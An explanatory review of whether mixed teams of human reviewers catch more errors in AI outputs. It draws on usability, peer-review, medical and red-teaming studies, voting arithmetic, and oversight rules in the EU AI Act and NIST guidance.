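# Whether mixed teams of reviewers catch more errors in AI outputs

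## What reviewing AI outputs involves and what makes a team diverse

Human review of AI outputs means that people check what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. The output can be anything a person may check, such as an answer, a prediction, a diagnosis, code or a report. For example, radiologists look over the marks a model has put on a scan, and lawyers look up the cases a model cites. Teams often do this work, and official guidance often recommends that they mix skills, experience and points of view, on the grounds that different people notice different problems.

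Few experiments have tested whether mixed teams find more errors than teams of similar people, and hardly any have varied the make-up of a team while its members check AI outputs. Most of the relevant evidence comes from older kinds of checking, such as software inspection, usability review (where evaluators look for faults in an interface), scientific peer review and medicine. This evidence may apply only partly to AI outputs.

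### The reviewer's task

A reviewer first reads the output for anything that looks wrong, then checks whether each suspected error is real, and finally accepts, corrects or rejects the output. For example, a pharmacist checking a model's summary of a patient's medicines may notice a dose that looks too high, consult the patient's record, and find that the summary is correct. Removing the dose anyway would be under-reliance, which means rejecting a model's output when it is right. Over-reliance means accepting an output when it is wrong, whether the reviewer missed the error or noticed it and let it pass.

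Review does little good if the reviewer has no power to act. The European Union's AI Act makes that power a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system (European Commission text as of July 2026). They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the output automatically.

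American insurance regulators are moving the same way. Their national association drafted new questions for examiners in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the questions cover whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, whether overrides actually happen, and whether the reviewer is qualified to evaluate the tool. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a US government draft guide on using AI in cybersecurity assessments, which calls for review by "qualified personnel". These criteria concern whether an individual reviewer is competent and can override decisions in practice, so five people with identical training could meet all of them.

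### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the real errors that a reviewer or team finds. A false alarm is something correct that is reported as an error. In an invented example, a model writes a report containing 100 factual claims, of which 20 are wrong. Ana, an accountant, marks 15 claims as wrong, 12 of them correctly. Ben, an engineer, marks 16, 10 of them correctly. Their lists share six real errors and one false alarm. The pair's detection rate and number of false alarms depend on which of the marked claims it reports.

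| Who reports, and what | Real errors found (of 20) | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 12 | 60% | 3 |
| Ben alone | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| The pair: anything that either marked | 16 | 80% | 8 |
| The pair: only what both marked | 6 | 30% | 1 |

The same two reviews give different results depending on how they are combined. Pooling the lists raises the detection rate well above Ana's but more than doubles the number of false alarms. Keeping only the items both reviewers flagged nearly eliminates false alarms, but the pair then misses 14 errors, more than either reviewer missed alone.

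Coverage is the share of all errors found by at least one member of a team, here 80%, and it depends on how much the members' findings overlap. A team that reports everything anyone marked has a detection rate equal to its coverage, while a team that drops items after discussion can have a lower one. Ana missed eight errors and Ben missed ten, but only four were missed by both. If Ben had missed all eight of the errors Ana missed, he would have added only false alarms. Correlated errors are mistakes that reviewers tend to make on the same items, so that one reviewer does not correct another. Much of the case for mixed teams rests on the hope that people who differ from each other make fewer of these errors.

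Somebody has to check each false alarm, and a mistaken "correction" introduces an error into a correct output. False alarms matter most when the model is usually right. If 990 of 1,000 outputs are correct and a team wrongly flags 3% of those, it raises about 30 false alarms while catching at most ten real errors. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors. Researchers can know this number if they plant the errors or have an answer key, but an organisation checking live outputs seldom learns how many it missed.

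### Kinds of diversity

"Diverse" covers several kinds of difference between people, and a team can have one kind without the others. Functional diversity means differences in profession, role or field of knowledge, like that between Ana and Ben. Level of experience is separate, since two accountants may be thirty years apart in practice. A novice has little tested skill at the task under review, and an expert has a lot. These labels depend on the task, so a senior surgeon is an expert at surgery but a novice at checking computer code.

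Cognitive diversity means differences in how people weigh evidence and reach a judgment. For example, one radiologist may call back every patient with a doubtful scan, while another from the same training programme waits for a clear sign. Differences in political or moral opinion matter most where people disagree about what counts as an error. Demographic diversity means differences in age, sex, ethnicity and similar traits. It sometimes comes with relevant knowledge, as when a speaker of a dialect notices that a model has misread a phrase, but a person's demographic group is a poor substitute for testing that knowledge.

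Evidence about one kind of diversity is not evidence about another. If a lawyer and a programmer together catch more errors than two programmers do, that doesn't show whether two programmers of different ages would catch more than two of the same age. Guidance tends to group the different kinds together. CSIRO's *Diverse Team*, a recommendation from Australia's national science agency for teams that build AI systems, recommends in a single sentence that teams vary in gender, race, age, sexual orientation and expertise. It credits such teams with identifying biases, but lists poorer communication and more conflict as drawbacks. It gives no figures on errors found, and most of its examples are companies' own diversity and inclusion programmes.

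### Separate work and joint work

A team's design includes how its members work together as well as who they are. In a nominal team, reviewers work separately and someone merges their findings afterwards. Ana and Ben, who never spoke, were a nominal team. Members of an interacting team talk before the team reports. Their discussion counts as deliberation when they exchange reasons and may change their verdicts.

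The difference between nominal and interacting teams matters for the table above because variety could help in one and do little in the other. A nominal team has to choose a rule for merging its lists, and anyone can inspect that rule. In an interacting team, members settle disagreements as they talk. Ben may persuade Ana to drop a false alarm, or he may drop a correct objection because she sounds surer. A team that can see the model's answer may also rely on it more than its members would alone. Many working teams combine the two arrangements, with members reading separately and then meeting.

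### A fair comparison

Part of the mixed pair's gain over Ana alone comes from adding a second reviewer, rather than from variety. Suppose Ana's partner had been Asha, an equally good accountant. Asha finds 12 errors, nine of which Ana also found, and raises three false alarms, two of which Ana also raised. Together they find 15 errors, a detection rate of 75%, with four false alarms. The mixed pair's detection rate was 20 percentage points higher than Ana's alone but only five points higher than the two accountants', and the mixed pair raised twice as many false alarms as the accountants did.

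A fair test checks whether a mixed team finds more errors than a team of similar people of the same size, with the same time and at the same cost. If an engineer charges twice what an accountant does, a team that costs the same as Ana and Ben would be three accountants. Time matters because people from different fields may spend part of a meeting explaining their terms to each other. If the outsider is also better at the task, a gain from skill will look like a gain from diversity. Both teams must also merge their findings by the same rule, since changing the rule alone moved Ana and Ben's result from 30% to 80%.

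### What official texts ask for

The best-known guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Item Govern 3.1, in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risks throughout a system's life. Its examples, "diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds", cover nearly every kind of difference described above. The framework's chapter on its users, NIST's *Audience* (2023), also describes teams that are diverse in both demography and discipline as ideal.

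NIST's reason is that a diverse team shares ideas and assumptions more openly, which creates opportunities to bring problems to the surface. This is plausible, but it concerns discussion among people who manage risk, a much wider job than checking outputs, and NIST gives no detection rate. In another item, Measure 1.3, NIST calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A team of near-identical outsiders would meet this criterion, because it concerns independence rather than diversity.

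The wording of Govern 3.1 may change. According to a notice now at the head of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House tasked the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 with removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress. Govern 3.1 falls under a heading on those topics. A revised version could still keep disciplines and expertise while dropping demographics, which would at least separate the claim about expertise from the claim about demographics that the current text combines with it.

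NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion document of July 2024, comes closer to the checking of outputs. It deals with red teams, groups of people who probe a model for failures. There NIST ties the quality of a red team's results to its members' background and expertise, and adds that demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse teams can identify flaws in the varied settings where people will use the model. It describes four make-ups:

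- members of the public, who may be more effective in large groups;
- specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity;
- a combination of the two, in which experts might verify or modify the prompts that the public wrote;
- people working together with an AI system.

Teams have been at least as varied in practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes red teams that ranged from subject experts to random samples of community members to language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation and ethicists for problems of values, but it gives no count of what each group found. Red-teaming also differs from ordinary review because a red team provokes bad outputs, while a reviewer takes whatever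 outputs come, most of which may be fine. False alarms are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for reviewers.

The EU's provision is narrower and, unlike NIST's, binding. Article 14(5) of the AI Act concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission text exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

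The word "separately" suggests a nominal team. When the verdicts are merged, either person can block a match by declining to confirm it, which counts as an objection in the table's terms. This arrangement should therefore stop more false matches than a single checker would, but also reject more true ones.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this class of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

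The Act also does not require the two people to differ in any way. Recital 73 of its explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two colleagues with the same training could satisfy the rule even if they tend to misjudge the same faces.

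## How reviewers with different skills cover different errors

A nominal team, whose members review separately and pool their findings, can catch more errors when those members have different skills. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose and a lawyer can spot a repealed statute without either having to persuade the other. How much the team gains depends on which errors each reviewer is likely to find.

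### Calculating a team's coverage

Suppose that reviewer 1 finds a particular error with probability p₁, reviewer 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to reviewer n. The team misses the error only if every member misses it. If the members search independently, so that one person's success does not change another's chances, their probabilities of missing it multiply:

Chance that the team finds the error = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

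The team's expected coverage is the average of this figure over all the errors in the output. The averaging has to come last because reviewers' overall detection rates do not show how much their finds overlap. Two reviewers who each find half the errors may find the same half or opposite halves.

In an invented example, an output contains equal numbers of factual and legal errors. Reviewer A, a fact-checker, finds 80% of the factual errors and 20% of the legal ones. Reviewer B, a lawyer, finds 20% of the factual errors and 80% of the legal ones.

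| Team | Factual errors | Legal errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 80% or 20% | 20% or 80% | 50% |
| Two reviewers like A | 96% | 36% | 66% |
| A with B | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The mixed pair leads by 18 percentage points because B is strong on the legal errors that A tends to miss. A second A is also weak on legal errors, and she spends much of her effort on factual errors that the first A has already caught. Greater skill doesn't explain the lead, since every reviewer here has the same 50% detection rate.

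Which team covers more errors depends on the share that are factual. If nine errors in ten are factual, two reviewers like A cover 90%, while A with B still cover 84%. The two teams cover the same share when four errors in five are factual. An organisation that picks reviewers for variety, without knowing what its model tends to get wrong, may therefore choose a team that covers fewer errors than a uniform one would. The formula also leaves out the false alarms that each extra list brings.

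### Three levels of expertise on one interface

Applying the formula to real reviewers requires knowing how often each kind of person finds each error, and few studies publish that. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) reports it for a small usability review. Nielsen gave 64 people the same printed dialogue between a bank's telephone system and a customer who wants to move $1,000 from one account to another. The system asks for the amount in cents and reads a ten-digit account number back in pairs. It tells the customer that she has no access to the function only after she has confirmed everything. Nielsen counted 16 usability problems in the dialogue, including six that he had missed himself and added after reading the evaluators' lists.

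The evaluators came in three groups. The 31 novices were computer science students with no training in interface design. The 19 "regular" specialists had experience in usability, and the 14 "double" specialists also knew telephone-operated systems. On average a novice found 22% of the problems, a regular specialist 41% and a double specialist 60%.

Nielsen published the share of each group that found each problem, so readers can estimate how well pairs he never assembled would do. The table treats each share as one member's chance of finding the problem and assumes that the members of a pair search independently. It also separates out five problems that double specialists found at a rate at least 30 percentage points higher than regular specialists did. Nielsen traced all five to the use of a telephone instead of a screen.

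| Reviewers | All 16 problems | Five telephone problems | Other 11 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One double specialist | 60% | 73% | 54% |
| Two regular specialists | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Double specialist with novice | 66% | 76% | 61% |
| Double with regular specialist | 74% | 81% | 70% |
| Two double specialists | 80% | 92% | 74% |

Assuming independence seems reasonable here. When Nielsen drew random groups from his actual evaluators, groups of two to three double specialists found 81% to 90% of the problems, close to the 80% calculated for two.

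The best pair in the table is two double specialists. The pair does six points worse if a regular specialist replaces one of them, and 14 points worse if a novice does. This is because, in Nielsen's figures for each of the 16 problems, the novices never outperformed the double specialists, and the regular specialists did so on only two problems, by four points at most. When one candidate is at least as likely as another to find each error, the stronger candidate is always the better partner under the formula, however different the weaker one is.

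Replacing one of two regular specialists with a double specialist raises coverage from 61% to 74%. Coverage rises by 29 points for the telephone problems but only five points for the rest. One of the telephone problems was that the menu gave the number to press before saying what it was for, so callers had to remember each number until they heard the description. Of the double specialists, 71% noticed this, compared with 11% of the regular specialists. The order matters much less on a screen, where users can see both at once, so people who had worked mainly with screens had little reason to look for it. The contrast between the columns is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the five problems are the ones with the largest gaps.

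The results suggest that a reviewer with a different kind of skill adds coverage when the team lacks that skill, while a weaker reviewer with the same skill may catch only the kinds of errors that a second strong reviewer would catch more of. Nielsen tested only part of this. His double specialists had telephone knowledge on top of usability training, but he had no group of telephone engineers without that training, so no group in his study differed from the specialists as B differs from A. He also looked at one short dialogue and gave no count of false alarms.

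More experienced reviewers are not always more skilled, either. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people found an average of 56% of the errors in spreadsheets. Qualified accountants caught slightly more than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users caught no more than inexperienced ones.

A uniform team can also misjudge how many problems it has missed. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) uses a simpler formula for the number of problems that i evaluators find, N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ), where N is the total number of problems and λ is the average chance that one evaluator finds a given problem. The formula closely fitted the data from 11 studies, although Nielsen and Landauer saw signs of a small positive correlation between different people's findings.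 It treats evaluators as interchangeable, so it would predict that both pairs in the invented example find 75% of the problems. It gives a total of 12 problems when fitted to the novices' findings on the banking dialogue, but the correct total of 16 when fitted to the findings of either specialist group.

### Which differences broaden a scientific review

A much larger sample comes from scientific peer review, which again does not involve AI outputs. In *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) studied the 4,991 papers submitted to ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Most papers had three reviewers. The researchers used only the first version of each review, written before any discussion, so each paper's reviewers formed a nominal team.

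Goyal and colleagues had no list of the errors in each paper. They measured "coverage", meaning how much a pair of reviews addressed between them, in two ways. The first was how much of the paper's abstract at least one of the two reviews touched on, in wording or in meaning. The second was the range of criteria, such as originality, soundness and clarity, and of types of argument in the two reviews. They also measured how much the reviews repeated each other.

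Goyal and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers on the same paper, because a simple comparison of all mixed and uniform pairs would be misleading. An interdisciplinary paper tends to get reviewers from several fields, and it might draw wide-ranging comments from anybody. A mixed pair may also include someone who knows little about the topic. If reviewers 1 and 2 work on different topics and reviewers 1 and 3 work on the same one, subtracting the second pair's score from the first pair's removes the influence of the paper and of reviewer 1, which both pairs share.

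Differences between reviewers 2 and 3 remain. The researchers adjusted for each reviewer's background and expertise on the paper. They estimated expertise from the overlap between the paper's text and the reviewer's own publications. They also adjusted for other ways the pairs differed, because reviewers from different regions usually also work for different organisations. A second analysis, which matched mixed and uniform pairs with similar characteristics, showed the same pattern but had too few matches to test differences in organisation.

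| Reviewers differ in | Ground covered within the paper | Range of criteria and arguments | Overall repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic | Wider | No clear effect | Less |
| Seniority | No clear effect | Slightly wider | Less |
| Co-author network | No clear effect | Slightly wider | Less |
| Organisation | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less |
| Geographical region | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

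On scales from 0 to 1, a difference in topic between reviewers widened their coverage of the paper by about 0.1, while differences in seniority and co-author network widened the range of criteria they used by less than 0.01. A difference in topic may also narrow the range of criteria and arguments, by about as much as it widened coverage, but these estimates are too uncertain to count as a finding.

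Differences in reviewers' subject knowledge thus did the most to make them cover different parts of a paper, which fits Nielsen's results on the telephone problems. Pairs with more expertise on the paper also covered more of it and repeated each other less. Senior conference staff rated reviews from mixed pairs no lower than others, so poor or irrelevant reviews probably do not explain the results. But wider coverage is only a precondition for finding more errors, because a reviewer can discuss a proof at length without noticing that it is wrong.

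### Assigned reading roles

Giving an existing reviewer a different task is much cheaper than hiring someone with a different background. Software engineers have tried this in a method called perspective-based reading. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) explains that each inspector reads a document from one stakeholder's perspective, following a scenario written for that role. For example, an inspector in the tester's role works out how to generate test cases from a list of requirements. This inspector will get stuck on a requirement that is too vague to test, which an ordinary reader might overlook.

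Many of the experiments favour assigned roles. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) cites a 1996 experiment by Basili and colleagues, in which professional developers inspected requirements documents more effectively with perspective-based reading than with other techniques. Two replications supported the result, and a study of 50 trained students found the method more effective than checklists. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) reports that Basili and colleagues also found that teams covered more by combining inspectors with different perspectives. It applies the same idea to AI reviewers by giving them personas, but notes that pooling independent readers could raise the number of false alarms.

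Other results are less favourable. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites an experiment on software design diagrams in which checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective-based readers found 69%, but the checklist readers took longer. In its own experiment, reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers with no set method.

Even the favourable experiments don't establish the cause. A scenario makes each inspector work through the document more actively, and different scenarios direct inspectors to different parts of it. Either effect could increase the number of defects found. An experimenter could separate the two by giving every member of one team the tester's scenario and dividing the tester's, designer's and user's scenarios among the members of another.

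Land's 2000 doctoral thesis, *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, tested roles that only organise a meeting (moderator, reader and recorder) in groups reviewing program code. The roles brought limited benefits, mainly by getting groups to go through their members' individual findings systematically. Groups with roles also reported more new false alarms than groups without them. These roles don't specify what kind of error a reviewer should look for, so Land's result is not evidence against perspective-based reading. Land suggested that reading techniques might improve reviewers' performance.

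Whether an assigned role can replace a real difference in background depends on why a reviewer misses errors. A role helps a reviewer who doesn't look in the right place, but it does little for one who looks and doesn't recognise what is wrong. Suppose that A, the fact-checker, finds only 20% of legal errors because she skips half the legal passages and recognises 40% of the errors in the rest. If she is told to read as a lawyer, she reads all the legal passages and finds 40% of the legal errors, but she has less time for facts and finds only 60% of the factual ones. A team of one A reading as a lawyer and one reading as usual has 72% coverage, compared with 66% for two A's reading as usual and 84% for A with a real lawyer.

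### Different professions reviewing the same AI outputs

Few studies compare what different professions find in the same AI outputs. The most detailed, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical experts checked the answers section by section. When these reviewers disagreed with each other or with an AI judge about a section, general practitioners and trained fact-checkers separately decided whether it contained an error. The table uses the general practitioners' decisions.

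| Reviewers | Detection rate | Share of flagged sections that contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 89% |
| Medical experts | 12% | 80% |

The medical experts found the fewest errors, and ranking the groups by the fact-checkers' decisions gave the same order. This does not show that medical knowledge is useless for the task, because the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew. The groups also checked different sets of sections, which Cecil and Freedman had not assigned at random. The difference in procedure may explain much of the gap. If so, requiring experts to look things up would help more than changing the mix of professions.

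The groups commented on somewhat different things. Missing information came up in 25% of the medical experts' comments, compared with 18% of the AI researchers' and 14% of the students'. Problems with numbers came up in 19% of the students' comments but only 6% of the experts'. However, every group made some comments of every type, so the groups overlapped far more than A and B.

Cecil and Freedman did not calculate coverage for different teams, but the detection rates, taken at face value, imply that an AI researcher and a medical expert would together cover at most 49% of the errors, even if they never found the same one. Two AI researchers would cover more than that even if only a third of the second one's findings were new, because the medical expert would find so few errors.

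People within one profession also differ. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians, mostly hospital specialists and general practitioners, checked the same 30 AI summaries of hospital discharge letters. Specialty made no difference to the overall scores, but pairs of clinicians agreed only moderately on individual items, with a median of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was weakest on medication, the section where the model also invented the most information. The study had no answer key, so it cannot show whether the clinicians were catching different errors or making different mistakes of their own.

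Two people from different professions may disagree for the same reasons as two people from the same profession. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* compared a model's answers with those of a radiation oncologist and a medical physicist, who each read doctors' notes to identify which part of the body was to be treated. All three agreed in 78.8% of cases. The model's answer matched only the oncologist's in six cases and only the physicist's in one. The oncologist reported using clinical experience to interpret ambiguous notes, and the researchers suggest that the physicist may have given more weight to explicit orders. Because the study included only one person from each profession, its results can't show whether their differences came from professional training or personal habit.

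*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) hints at a similar pattern. It describes a multidisciplinary team that classified errors in AI answers to questions about research. The team's software developer concentrated on technical faults, such as the model's failure to extract information from a text or handle different file formats.

Claims about mixed teams in medicine rely heavily on red-teaming workshops. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review from 2026, says that interdisciplinary groups search more comprehensively for a model's weaknesses. In one of the exercises it draws on, reported in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical staff, with at least one clinical and one computing expert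 at every table. The participants wrote 376 prompts, and 20.1% of the responses from four versions of ChatGPT were inappropriate.

Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants contributed ways of phrasing prompts that tested the model's limits. Both skills are more useful for provoking errors than for checking finished outputs. Participants from different fields also disagreed about what counted as an appropriate response, so six medical students graded every response again to make the verdicts consistent.

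In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report running a similar workshop with 46 participants in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. In about two hours the groups found 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful responses. The researchers argue that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise.

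Some of the workshop examples support the idea that reviewers with different skills catch different errors. One model recommended a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or another condition that the operation would not help. An engineer would probably have missed that error. Other errors could be spotted without medical training. When a participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, the model described a marked improvement in the patient's spine. Another model made up a patient's liver-disease score, which was not in the prompt. Every group in both workshops was mixed, so the workshops cannot show how many more errors were caught because of the mix. Organisers could find out by giving the same responses to mixed groups, groups of only clinicians and groups of only engineers.

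## How separate verdicts combine and why shared mistakes reduce the gain

Pooling lists works when each reviewer can point to a particular error. Many reviews instead end in a single verdict on the whole output, for example that a diagnosis is right or that code is unsafe to release. The most familiar way to combine such verdicts is by majority vote.

### Majority voting

Suppose that three reviewers each judge 70% of outputs correctly and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

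0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such reviewers, it is right 83.7% of the time. Voting helps only if the reviewers do better than chance. If three reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

If the three reviewers always err on the same outputs, they always vote the same way and are still right only 70% of the time. Most teams probably fall in between, because some outputs mislead almost everybody. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time on 75 ordinary outputs and 10% of the time on 25 misleading ones, which is again 70% overall. How much voting helps then depends on whether the same outputs mislead all three.

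| Pattern of errors | One reviewer right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| All three always err on the same outputs | 70% | 70% |
| The same 25 outputs mislead all three | 70% | 73.6% |
| Errors are independent | 70% | 78.4% |
| A different 25 outputs mislead each reviewer | 70% | 86.4% |

The bottom row is the best case for a mixed team. Its reviewers are no more skilled than those in the other rows, but when an output misleads one of them, the other two usually outvote her. Adding reviewers is no substitute for this if they all share the same weakness. A very large team misled by the same 25 outputs would be right about nearly all the ordinary outputs and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy could not exceed about 75%.

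Majority voting can also waste specialist knowledge. In the earlier example, the lawyer found 80% of the legal errors and the fact-checker found 20%. A team of one lawyer and two such fact-checkers would catch 87% of the legal errors if it reported everything that any member marked. If two members had to mark each error, the team would catch only 30%, because the lawyer is usually the only one who notices. Voting therefore suits reviewers who can all judge the same question but have different blind spots, and works badly when only one member is qualified to see the problem.

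### Averaging numerical estimates

Some verdicts are numbers, such as a quality score or an estimate of how many errors a report contains. A team can average these. An equation known as the diversity prediction theorem relates the error of the average to the errors of the individuals:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose a report contains 10 errors and three reviewers estimate 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, which is off by 1, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average of 11, is (25 + 1 + 16) ÷ 3 = 14. The equation gives 1 = 15 − 14.

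The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. Greater variance lowers the team's error only if the average individual error does not rise by as much, and a new member usually changes both.

| Fourth reviewer's estimate | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the team's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fourth reviewer | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 23 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 16 |
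| 4 | 20.25 | 19.69 | 0.56 |

Both possible newcomers are further from the truth than anyone already on the team, and both increase the variance. The one who says 23 makes the team's answer much worse. The one who says 4 improves it slightly, because the others guessed too high on average. The theorem is true in both cases, so an organisation can't use it to predict which newcomer it is about to hire. It is also different from the Hong and Page theorem, which concerns teams that search for solutions.

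Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) found the same conflict in the computer simulations they report in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* In each of their three studies, a change that made the simulated decision-makers less accurate also made the group more diverse.

### Shared errors among trainees reading cancer scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the gain from combining verdicts among 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee classified the same 30 chest scans as cancerous or benign. Laboratory examination after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up had confirmed the benign cases. The trainees worked alone, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards by taking the majority verdict of every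 possible committee of three within each group.

The trainees were diagnosing patients rather than reviewing AI outputs, but three of the four groups saw predictions from an AI system that was right about 25 of the 30 scans. One group saw them during the workshop, one while judging the scans, and one at both stages. The last column of the table gives the accuracy committees would have reached if their members' errors had been independent.

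| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, the committees' votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the average trainee. If the trainees' errors had been independent, the gain would have been 7.8 points, so shared mistakes removed about two-thirds of the possible gain.

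AI help during the task made the trainees' errors less alike, even though everyone saw the same AI prediction. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had also got it wrong. The average was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with AI help while judging. Trainees made fewer errors with AI help, but that explains only part of the drop. If the same number of errors had fallen on scans at random, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The excess over chance fell from about 20 people to about 5.

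One reason is that the trainees rejected the AI's verdict more often when it was wrong (67% of the time) than when it was right (23%). Trainees who had AI only while judging were more accurate overall than those without AI because they raised fewer false alarms, but they found fewer of the cancers (71% compared with 79%). Their committees were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 83.3% of the time.

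AI help in the workshop made individual trainees more accurate, but the gap between real and independent committees widened from 5.1 to 6.4 points. The researchers suggest that this kind of training led novices to approach cases in the same way. If so, shared training can make reviewers both better and more alike, so a team improves less than its members' individual scores imply.

He and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, to test whether the benefit of AI help lasts after the help ends. One group had AI for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. On those last scans, its committees fell 2.6 points short of what they would have achieved if their members' errors had been independent, compared with 5.2 points for committees of trainees who had never had AI. All the participants in both experiments were novices who had heard the same lecture, which may be part of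 why the unaided trainees' errors overlapped so much. Neither experiment tested whether errors would overlap less in committees of people with different training.

### How similar in skill the reviewers must be

A majority vote gives a weak reviewer as much say as a strong one. If three reviewers make independent errors and have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, their majority vote is right 78.5% of the time, which beats the best of them. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the average is the same and the vote is right 79.2% of the time, but the team would do better to rely on its 90% reviewer alone.

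Doctors' diagnoses show the same pattern. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account of the study, groups of different sizes beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate, and did worse than that member when accuracy differed too much.

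Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) later quantified "similar" in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*. They used verdicts from 13 people who had each checked the same 300 lower-back X-rays for signs of serious disease, and from another 14 who had read sets of 100 magnetic resonance images. They scored each reader with Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images the reader catches plus the share of normal images the reader correctly clears, minus 1. A reader who catches 80% of the abnormal images and clears 90% of the normal ones scores 0.7, while guessing scores 0.

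Groups of three beat their own best reader when members' scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and did worse than that reader when they differed by more. The threshold comes from small samples of readers, so it is better treated as a rough guide than as a cut-off for other tasks.

Voting scored higher than the average reader every time on the combined index. The improvement was less dependable for catching disease than for avoiding false alarms. Nearly every simulated group of three cleared more of the normal X-rays than its average member, but a fair number of groups of three and five caught no more of the abnormal ones. A team mainly worried about missed errors may therefore need more voters, or a rule that acts on fewer than half the votes. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested such rules, called quorum rules, on mammograms in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*.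 These rules and the majority vote all caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms.

The back-pain readers were chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists, but the study did not test functional diversity. The researchers drew groups without regard to profession and did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones. Their result concerns differences in skill. It suggests that mixed teams should avoid large gaps in skill, because votes from people in another field who are much worse at the task can make the team less accurate than its best member, even when their errors are different.

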